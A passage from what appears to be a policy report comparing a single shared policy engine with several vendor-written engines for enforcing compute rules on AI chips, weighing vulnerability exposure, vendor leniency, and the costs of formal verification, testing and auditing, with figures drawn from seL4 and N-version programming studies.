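Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, studied a program that moves between five operating systems to frustrate attackers. They similarly found that moving can make matters worse when the attacker needs only one quick success, and that security does not rise steadily with diversity. In 500 simulated trials, the attacker had to keep control for three intervals in a row. The attacker succeeded in 79% of trials when the program moved at random, but in only 2% when it rotated among the most dissimilar systems, even though the average share of time on a vulnerable system was nearly the same (54% and 49%).

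In their simulation the defender decides which system runs next, but chip buyers choose their own brand. A regulator could make some of that choice instead if one vendor's chips supported several engines. If it assigned an engine to each cluster at random, an operator with one cluster would have a 10% chance of getting an exposed engine, however many engines there were. An operator with many clusters would still receive some of each. Aarne and Petrie propose similarly assigning hardware devices to customers at random, so that someone who had corrupted a batch could not buy all of it.

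Automated diversity also takes away the attacker's choice of engine. The survey *SoK* calls the protection probabilistic, because an attack may still succeed by chance. A few such successes would not provide enough chips for a large training run, but a single success might be enough to copy a model.

Most economic arguments for diversity assume that owners want to be safe. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012), in *Software diversity*, model two computer owners who run the same vulnerable software. Each can keep it and share the risk of another attack, or pay to switch. If switching costs less than sharing the risk, then in the stable outcomes one owner switches and the other stays. The model treats every computer as equally valuable, so it leaves out targeted attacks. It also does not apply to an owner who wants the rules to fail, because this owner would pay to switch to the vulnerable software.

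Remedies that rely on insurance have the same difficulty. Geer, Jardine and Leverett argue in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that concentration affects the threat, the vulnerability and the impact of an attack. They want more diverse systems and firms, and they want insurers to consider concentration when setting prices. Higher premiums might push a company away from a dominant engine that could stop its chips. But they would do nothing about false permits, because the operator who benefits from one has no loss to insure.

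### Many reviewers on one engine, or a few on each

If the number of competent reviewers is fixed, a shared engine gets more scrutiny than each of several separate engines would. Suppose there are four teams, and each team that examines an engine halves the chance that a hole remains. If review by one team leaves a 10% chance, review by all four would leave 1.25%. Four independent engines, each reviewed by one team, would then be safer only for rules that still worked with half the fleet exposed.

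That calculation overstates the case for the shared engine if the later teams look where the first one looked, but it may not if they use different methods. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different ways of searching for software faults complemented each other better than independent searches would have. Openness alone does not guarantee such searches, and flaws in the public TPM code went unnoticed for a long time. Aarne and Petrie want rewards for people who report flaws, and a programme that gives researchers randomly selected devices to attack.

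Attackers would concentrate on the shared engine too. An intelligence agency that found a hole might keep it secret and use it. It is an open question whether the extra reviewers would outweigh the extra attackers, and this probably depends on how much governments pay the reviewers.

### How quickly vendors repair a hole

A repair within 30 days would interrupt an operator who needed 100 days on 11,600 chips. An operator with ten times as many chips would have finished in 10 days. Fast repair therefore protects better against small operators than against large ones, unless the vendor repairs the hole before anyone uses it.

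A fleet with one shared engine can still have a weakest brand, because vendors may release repairs at different times. One team could fix the shared code in a day, but every vendor would still have to sign and release the fix. Until the last vendor did so, evaders could move to its chips.

With separate engines, a regulator that learns of a vulnerability could suspend licences for the affected brand and leave the other three running. With a shared engine, it would have to stop the whole fleet or let it run unguarded, and few governments would idle the world's AI chips over a violation that might not be happening.

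### Vendors and states with reasons to be lenient

The holes described so far are accidents that operators exploit. A vendor might also write a lenient engine on purpose, or make little effort to write a strict one. Nobody has measured this for policy engines, because no market for them exists, but vendors would have an incentive to be lenient. A false block brings complaints and may lose a sale, while a false permit does the vendor no harm unless an auditor finds it.

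If its measurements of a training run were uncertain by 1%, the vendor could always report the lowest plausible total without breaking the specification. Customers who worked close to the threshold would prefer its chips, which would give competitors a reason to do the same. Dishonest buyers would seek out a weak engine, and honest buyers might not avoid one, since most buyers are poorly equipped to judge a chip's security.

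A shared engine would end this competition. Vendors could still lobby together for a lenient specification, but regulators and other states would be able to see the result. If separate engines remain, the regulator could specify which way to resolve doubtful measurements, test every engine on the same borderline cases, and fine vendors for false permits. It could also pay an independent team to write each engine, although the vendor would still control the signing key.

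States have similar reasons to distrust each other's engines. If each bloc wrote the engine for its own chips, neither would have to fear that a rival's code could shut down its data centres. But each would suspect the other of enforcing the rules leniently on its own companies, and a treaty is worth little to a state that trusts only the engine on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie propose either a jointly reviewed design or a processor from each bloc in every device. Both proposals address both fears, while separate national engines address only the first.

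Inspecting finished hardware would not reveal a lenient engine. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, which gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. If all 11,600 chips in the training example were altered, the chance would exceed 99.99%, provided that the tests recognise an altered device. But a lenient engine would be on every chip of its brand, and each chip would match its approved design. A rival's experts would have to examine the engine's code and test its verdicts to find out that it was lenient.

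## What each additional engine costs to verify and audit

Every state or regulator that relied on a fleet with four engines would have to examine all four. The total cost depends on which parts of the work must be repeated for each new engine.

### The work behind one trusted engine

The work begins with the specification, which turns a law into exact instructions for programmers. Developers write the engine, then test it or prove mathematically that it follows the specification. Outside reviewers look for mistakes and backdoors, and a certification body may check the evidence against a security standard. Each later change to the code, the ruleset or the chips requires repeating part of this work. Even a change to the data alone needs a check, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

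Littlewood and colleagues note that coding costs multiply with the number of versions but that some other costs grow more slowly. A regulator needs only one specification, although it may have to spend more to remove ambiguities so that different teams read it the same way. Several versions also make coordination more expensive.

A poor specification makes coordination much harder. In the NASA experiment with 20 programs, each team sent the organisers an average of 150 questions, according to Bishop, compared with 11 in the later flight-control experiment. At those rates, four vendors would send 600 questions in the first case and 44 in the second.

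Petrie and Aarne expect auditors to find firmware harder to verify on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor. If each vendor wrote its engine as firmware for its own chips, auditors would face that difficulty once per vendor.

### Counting the checks

Suppose four vendors each have three generations of chips in use, and a regulator issues four rulesets a year. If each vendor has its own engine, the regulator needs 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 checks a year to test every ruleset on every generation of each vendor's chips. A shared engine would need only 3 × 4 = 12, provided one check per generation covered every vendor's chips.

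That count understates the checks a shared engine needs. Different vendors' chips have different counters and clocks, so the regulator would have to confirm that the engine reads all 12 kinds of chip correctly, which brings the number of checks back to 48. The shared engine saves work only on the decision logic, the code that compares a total with a threshold or reads a licence. If this code is the same on every chip generation, the regulator can check each engine's copy once per ruleset, which takes 4 checks a year for a shared engine and 16 for four separate ones.

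The table adds up both kinds of work, using the cost of one measurement check as the unit.

| Cost of one logic check | Shared engine, per year | Four engines, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 52 | 64 | 1.2 |
| 10 units | 88 | 208 | 2.4 |
| 100 units | 448 | 1,648 | 3.7 |

Four engines cost nearly four times as much to check as one only if checking the logic costs far more than checking the measurements. That could well be true if a computer checks the measurements automatically while people have to read the code.

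### What it costs to prove an engine correct

The seL4 project has published unusually detailed costs for proving software correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved that its C code follows a formal specification. They wrote the proof by hand for Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step.

Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and about 20 to prove correct. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into the seL4 proof itself. The total came to $362 per line of code. They estimate that a team repeating the work on a new kernel would need 8 person-years, or $127 per line. For comparison, they cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the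 second-highest level of the Common Criteria security standard, which requires less proof.

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives seL4's size as 8,700 lines of C. At the prices Klein and colleagues used, an engine of that size would cost about $1.1 million to write and prove, or $8.7 million to certify conventionally. Four engines would cost $4.4 million or $35 million. Spread over a million accelerators, the larger sum is $35 each. But a vendor with 10,000 chips in use would have to recover $870 per chip to certify its own engine conventionally. It might license a larger rival's engine instead, which would reduce the fleet's diversity.

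Time could be a bigger obstacle than money. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Designing seL4 and completing its first full proof took from April 2005 to July 2009, although this included a lot of new research. Four vendors could work in parallel, but each would need its own proof specialists.

Proof effort grows roughly with the square of code size, according to *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team. The original proof covered 7,500 lines and took 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. By the square rule, a 2,000-line policy engine would need about 0.8 person-years of proof, compared with 2.9 if effort grew in proportion to size.

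The square rule could also cancel the saving from a shared engine. A shared engine would have to support every vendor's chips, so it would be larger than any one vendor's engine. If it were twice as large, its proof would take four times the effort, as much as four separate engines. Developers could avoid this by putting the code for each vendor's counters in a separate module and proving the decision logic only once. The seL4 team's later work on a file system supports this approach. Proof effort there fell from 1.4 to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, partly because the file system was more modular, though the team had verified only small pieces of it.

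Each engine needs further verification whenever it changes, for as long as it is in use. On seL4, one person needed two or three days to verify small optimisations that had taken a day to write, while one large optimisation took five months. If a small change to the rules took as long as a small optimisation, it would need three or four days of work on a shared engine and 12 to 16 on four separate ones. Software rechecks all of seL4's proofs after each change and identifies which ones need repair, so the team does not have to start again.

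In return, verification uncovered 144 defects in the C code that earlier methods had missed. Testing and early use had found 16 before verification began in earnest. An earlier proof of the design had also exposed errors, including missing checks on users' input, an omission similar to the one that crashed CrowdStrike's sensor.

A proof covers only part of a system. The original seL4 proof left out 1,200 lines of start-up and assembly code, and a proof of a policy engine would not reveal a faulty hardware counter or a mistaken ruleset. A better proof of one engine also reduces the benefit of writing another. If every vendor proved its engine against the same specification, the proofs would already have removed most of the faults that a second engine could catch, and many of the remaining faults would be in the shared specification or ruleset.

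### Whether AI has made assurance cheaper

Developers once had to pay about N times as much for N versions of a program as for one, and Shape of Code notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create. But someone still has to establish what the right answers are. Ron and colleagues had to write a reference program and check it with 82 tests of their own before they could judge any of the coding agents' programs.

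Cheaper coding therefore changes the relative cost of several engines and one less than one might expect. Suppose an engine costs 100 units: 20 for the specification and shared tests, 20 for coding, and 60 for proof and review. Four engines cost 340 units, because they share only the specification and tests. If AI cuts coding costs by 90%, one engine costs 82 units and four cost 268, which is still more than three times as much.

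Making each additional engine much cheaper to verify and audit would require cheaper proof and review. Proof suits AI in one respect, because Isabelle checks the result, so a reviewer does not have to trust the model or read 200,000 lines of proof. The reviewer still has to confirm that the theorem expresses what the engine is supposed to do. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes a coding agent connected to Isabelle that can edit a proof, search for known facts and see what remains to be shown. Its experiments test, among other things, whether agents can formalise correctness proofs at a reasonable cost.

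Software such as seL4 is hard to verify. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a seL4 theorem to show why existing language models struggle with real systems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents a model that writes complete proofs for seL4 theorems, but the paper still describes proof development on such projects as largely human-driven.

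The cost is also high. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies one agent's average benchmark cost of $12.60 per problem by the 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals in seL4's proof, which gives $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees alone. Klein and colleagues' estimate for repeating the project implies about $0.8 million for six person-years of human proof work, at the prices of the time. On these figures, the agent would save little or nothing.

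The comparison is very rough. Wages have changed since 2014, benchmark problems may be harder or easier than a typical goal in seL4, and the calculation assumes the agent would succeed. The same paper proposes ways to reduce the fees, so the estimate could soon be out of date.

AI can also help with audits, as the Ethereum Foundation's agents did when they found the gossipsub flaw. But auditors would have to try to show that each engine has no serious flaws left, which is a different task from finding one.

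In a 2016 post, the seL4 team predicted that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within a few years. The 2026 papers suggest that proof is still expensive. *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), a post on the same blog, criticises papers that treat a lower ratio of proof to code as a sign of efficiency. A regulator comparing vendors' bids would do better to ask about person-years than about the length of the proofs.

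### How much testing a certificate would need

A vendor that cannot afford a proof has to rely on tests. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% after about 4,600 tests. An engine therefore has to pass that many in a row to give 99% confidence that its failure rate is at most one in 1,000. For a rate of one in 10,000, it has to pass about 46,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that the protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor completed such a test.

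A computer could run 46,000 simulated cases quickly, but the calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use, and nobody yet knows what real rulesets will look like. A repair could also introduce a new fault, so the cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the test count.

Using several engines does not shorten the testing. Because failures may be correlated, two engines that have each passed 4,600 tests could still fail together more than once in a million updates. To rule that out directly, a regulator would have to run about 4.6 million tests without both failing at once.

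Testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of use. A fault that rare may be acceptable on one computer, but among a million chips running the same engine, it would appear on some chip about every two days, provided its trigger depended on each chip's own workload.

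### Three ordinary engines or one good one

Once further testing of one engine brings little improvement, a second engine might be a better use of the money. Hatton's 1997 article *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* compared spending a fixed budget on three programs of ordinary quality, whose outputs are put to a vote, with spending it all on one excellent program. He concluded that the three programs together would be more reliable, even though their failures were correlated, and that their advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

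Knight and Leveson's results imply that a developer with three times the budget would have to make one program 19 times more reliable to match the gain from a vote among three student programs.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested the assumption that voting helps more as programs improve. They removed the worst of the 27 student programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose unevenly, reaching 92-fold when 12 programs were left. When they removed the best programs instead, the gain generally shrank. Apart from the initial dip, the results agreed with Hatton's.

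The NASA experiment with 20 programs gave the opposite result. The programs ran under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, and their reliability varied with the condition.

| Failures per million inputs, one program | How many times less often a vote among three failed |
|---|---|
| 28,928 | 12 |
| 6,387 | 64 |
| 472 | 3.4 |
| 83 | 4.9 |
| 73 | 4.3 |
| 38 | 2.1 |

Apart from the first row, voting generally helped less as the programs became more reliable. Van der Meulen's much larger collection of contest programs later showed the same pattern. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but they conclude that one can't assume diversity is always cheaper.

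In 2001, Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Hatton. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, he argued that a developer with limited time and money should almost always write one reliable program, even if the faults in separate programs are uncorrelated. Which conclusion is right depends on how quickly a program improves with extra effort, and nobody has measured that for policy engines.

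A fixed assurance budget has a different effect in a mixed fleet, where the engines don't vote. Suppose a shared engine with the whole budget fails on 1% of updates, while each of four engines with a quarter of the budget fails on 4%. The average loss of capacity rises from 1% to 4%. If a tenth of each engine's failures come from shared faults, all the chips stop on 0.4% of updates instead of 1%, but at least some chips stop on about 14%.

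Under these assumptions, four engines make total outages rarer only if less than a quarter of each engine's failures are shared. If the smaller budget only doubled the failure rate, that limit would rise to a half. Programs written by coding agents would probably stay below both limits, since three programs in the 2026 experiment failed together only about 5% as often as one program failed. Splitting the budget could make the worst outages rarer but small ones much more common.

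### Using a second engine as a test

Before it reaches any chip, a second engine can offset part of the work it adds by making differential testing possible. In an ordinary test, someone has to work out the right verdict for each input. Differential testing avoids most of that work because a computer can run both engines on millions of generated inputs, and people have to study only those on which the engines disagree.

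Researchers have tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. In about three years they reported some 300 bugs, and they never saw two independently written compilers give the same wrong answer.

The results may be less impressive for policy engines. Most of the compiler bugs were deep in the optimizers, which differ between compilers. The students' errors had more to do with the specification, where separate teams are more likely to make the same mistake. Much of a policy engine interprets rules, so it may resemble the students' programs more than a compiler. The Csmith tests also left out some difficult and rarely used features of C.

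Bishop calls the method back-to-back testing and reviews experiments that measured how many faults it finds. In one, researchers retested three reactor protection programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland, and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Of the other two, one was an error within the permitted tolerance and the other might not have been a fault. In a test on the anti-missile programs, the method found only 18 of 27 faults, but more labour-intensive methods found no more.

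Part of the difference came from how the researchers treated disagreements. In the reactor study, they examined all three programs whenever any two differed. In the anti-missile study, they counted a fault as found only if the majority was right. If two of three programs made the same mistake, the correct one was outvoted and the fault went unrecorded. Auditors comparing policy engines should therefore investigate every disagreement, even when only one engine differs.

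A regulator could get many of these benefits from an engine used only in the laboratory. This engine would not need certification, versions for each generation of chips or an update service, and it could be slow. Sha gives the example of using a simple, slow sorting program to check the output of a fast, complicated one. A laboratory engine would help to find faults before release, but it could not keep any chips running if the released engine still had a fault.

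The seL4 project shows that a second version can save money. Its developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about, and then translated it into C in about two person-months. Writing both took 2.2 person-years, while a standard cost model predicts 4 for a kernel of that size. Klein and colleagues recommend the method even for projects that do not plan a proof. An executable model of the rules could similarly serve as a draft for the final engine and as a reference for testing it.

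### Shared specifications and test suites

If the regulator published such a model, every vendor could use it to calculate expected verdicts automatically. Suppose a certificate required 46,000 test cases and a person needed one minute to work out each answer. One set would take about 770 hours, and four vendors working separately would need more than 3,000. With a machine-readable specification and a common conformance suite, they could avoid nearly all of this work. Bishop also reports that more formal specifications reduced the faults caused by gaps and ambiguities.

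The reactor protection study also shows how a common test can spread a mistake. An error in the acceptance test led to a fault that the original programs had in common. The programs had passed the test, and the researchers regarded them as perfect until a comparison with versions corrected by back-to-back testing revealed the fault.

Writing two separate specifications might expose such errors, but Bishop warns that the two might not mean the same thing. It would be less work to ask people who have not seen the model to derive a sample of the verdicts from the text of the law. If 1% of the suite's expected verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 230 cases would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. At ten minutes per case, checking the sample would take less than 40 hours. A random sample would probably miss a mistake that affected only a few cases, such as licences that expire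 on a leap day, so the reviewers should also deliberately include some unusual cases.
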